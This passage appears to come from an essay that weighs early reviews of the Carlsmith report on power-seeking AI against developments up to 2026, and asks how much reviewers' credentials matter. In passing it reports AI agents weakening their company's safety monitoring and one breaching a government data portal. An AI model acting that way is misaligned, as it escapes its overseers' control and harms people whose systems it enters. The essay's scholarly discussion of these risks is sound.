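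If a report may rely on specialists, so may its critics. Levinstein relied on them more thoroughly than anyone else in this dispute, rerunning their experiments with their own data. One could also argue that a philosopher was a sensible choice to write a report combining philosophy, economics and computer science, because the work required someone good at assembling arguments from several fields. Philosophers would then be sensible reviewers for the same reason.

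### How three of the judgments have fared

The first reviewers of the Carlsmith report wrote their reviews long before most people had used a language model. Aschenbrenner's review for Open Philanthropy is dated 10 August 2021, and Carlsmith published Wallace's and Thorstad's that December, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. Some of what they wrote can now be compared with what has happened since.

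Wallace gave a 10% probability that it would be possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070. We can find out before 2070 only if someone builds them. By 2026 AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and OpenAI's agents were acting independently enough for one to breach a government data portal. A reasonable person could think that the best systems of December 2026 already meet Carlsmith's definition of an APS system.

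Wallace's 10% estimate that APS systems will arrive by 2070 now looks much too low. Developers still have more than forty years, so even someone who disagrees would need to be very confident to keep his figure. If the systems do arrive by then, the result will favour Carlsmith's 65% over his 10% by a factor of 6.5.

Correcting this mistake would raise Wallace's probability of disempowerment above Carlsmith's 2021 estimate. If the first premise is given 90% and nothing else changes, Wallace's probability becomes 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 15%.

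Wallace also doubted that developers would teach AI systems their goals by a method as crude as feeding them training data. For the systems built so far, he was largely wrong. Developers shape language models' behavior mostly through training, and the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o shows how much a small amount of data can change it. He was right that developers would look for something less crude. Anthropic, for example, has written a constitution that describes how Claude should behave, and Carlsmith now works on it. But Claude still learns from the constitution through training.

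The probe experiments also count against Wallace's idea that building a system and understanding its goals would go together. Meta built LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters, when two leading methods could not reliably show whether it represented a simple sentence as true. Wallace could reply that LLaMA was far from an APS system and that building more advanced systems will require more understanding. Nobody can rule this out yet, but the record so far gives him less reason to put alignment difficulty as low as 30%. If he raised that figure, his total would be higher than 15%.

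Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty is harder to assess, because the premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of APS system. Carlsmith's wording also sets a high standard for the safe kind. Safe systems must not seek power in unintended ways on "any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed". A system that did so on one in ten million tasks would fail a hundred times in a billion tasks, and would not count as safe. Building a system that never fails could easily be much harder than building one that fails this rarely and still attracts customers, which is a reason to think 0.1% was too low from the start.

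The evidence since 2021 is mixed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". This is more encouraging than one might expect given the reviewers who gave the premise 70% or more, but as the title indicates, the paper still considers the problem unsolved. The OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring also support the premise if faulty objectives caused their behaviour, which nobody has established.

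None of this evidence is strong enough to make Thorstad and Carlsmith agree. To reach Carlsmith's 40%, someone who starts with a credence of 0.1% would need evidence about 670 times more likely if the premise is true than if it is false, while someone who starts at 10% would need evidence only six times more likely. Thorstad could therefore take account of everything that has happened and still have a very low credence. The events up to December 2026 can't show that he is wrong about the premise, but they make his original confidence harder to defend.

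### Whether it matters who makes an argument

Thorstad's qualifications don't matter for judging his distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. A reader can look for agents that have a use for power but don't pursue it, and the example would work equally well no matter who thought of it.

This advice is less helpful to a reader who can't check the argument. A reader who knows nothing about language models might find GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours very reassuring. Levinstein and Herrmann's reasons for distrusting such answers are fairly easy to follow once explained, but this reader would not have known to look for them. It would help them to know that the person interpreting the answers had not studied how models produce them, and that someone who had studied this advised caution.

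Degrees are an unreliable guide to who has studied what. Levinstein's *Curriculum Vitæ* lists a doctorate in philosophy, but a reader in 2023 would have had to look to his experiments for a reason to trust him about the inside of a language model. Jobs can mislead as well. In March 2026 Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* announced that he was on leave at Anthropic and would give up his university post that autumn to stay there. This suggests that people who build AI systems value his work, but it also gives him an interest in a company that sells them, as Carlsmith's job does. Neither worked for Anthropic when he estimated the risk.

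A specialist's opinion of the particular argument would serve a reader better. *An alignment journal features and policies* describes a planned journal in which a reviewer would write a short public assessment of each accepted paper, including its weaknesses and caveats. One aim is to help funders and people in neighbouring fields recognise good research. These readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but they would no longer have to guess from an author's degree whether a claim about language models was sound.

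Credentials are least useful for judging the probability estimates. No degree teaches people to predict AI takeovers, and neither the philosophers nor the computer scientists have a record of doing so successfully. Learning that one of them works with AI does little to help a lay reader decide whether to believe Thorstad's 0.1% or the engineer's 80%. The engineer probably knows more about how hard it is to make current systems behave as intended, which is a reason to ask for the details behind the 80%, but that estimate is also a guess about machines the engineer had never seen.
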